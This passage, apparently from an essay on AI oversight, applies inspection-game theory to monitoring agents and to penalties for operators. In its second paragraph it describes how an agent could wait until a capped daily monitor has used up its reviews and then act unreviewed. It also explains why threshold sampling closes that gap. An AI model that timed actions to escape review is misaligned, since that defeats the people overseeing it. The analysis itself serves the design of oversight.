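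Someone who can count inspections may know when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. With one visit for three days, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should come on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with 1/4 and on the third with 1/2. If the inspector commits to such a schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as a visit remains, but can break them freely after the last one.

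If a monitor reviews actions as they happen and stops after 400 reviews a day, an agent that notices the reviews could wait for the last one and then act knowing it won't be reviewed. A threshold rule avoids this because every action has the same 2% chance of review, however many reviews have already happened. Shuffling a closed list also avoids this, because all the actions are over before the draw begins.

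### Who responds to penalties

The deterrence argument fits an operator reasonably well. A company has money to lose, and it can read the contract and compare a fine with the cost of a delayed release. The argument fits less well if the people who decide to stay silent will receive bonuses for the release and won't pay any of the fine. A company that expects to fail unless it releases a model may also ignore a penalty it couldn't pay.

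The penalties also have to be real. According to an earlier version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the extra inspections in India more than doubled the chance that a plant would be cited for violating pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties or to identify plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit, so more frequent review raised p but had little effect on R.

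An agent may not respond to penalties. It has no money, and the threat of shutdown matters only if it wants to keep running or finish something later. An agent with an excessive drive to finish its task, like those OpenAI has described, may never weigh the chance of detection. An agent that plans ahead could be even harder to deter. If it values success 99 times as much as it fears detection, the formula requires a 99% chance of catching it.

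The threat of a fine can still affect agents indirectly, because the operator chooses how to train them and what access to give them. But fining the operator for every harmful action also increases what it gains by hiding one. If reporting an incident costs $1 million, hiding it saves the operator that amount, and at a 2% review rate the penalty for concealment has to be at least $49 million on top of the amount saved. If the principal reduces the cost of a self-reported incident to $100,000, a penalty of $4.9 million on top of the amount saved is enough.
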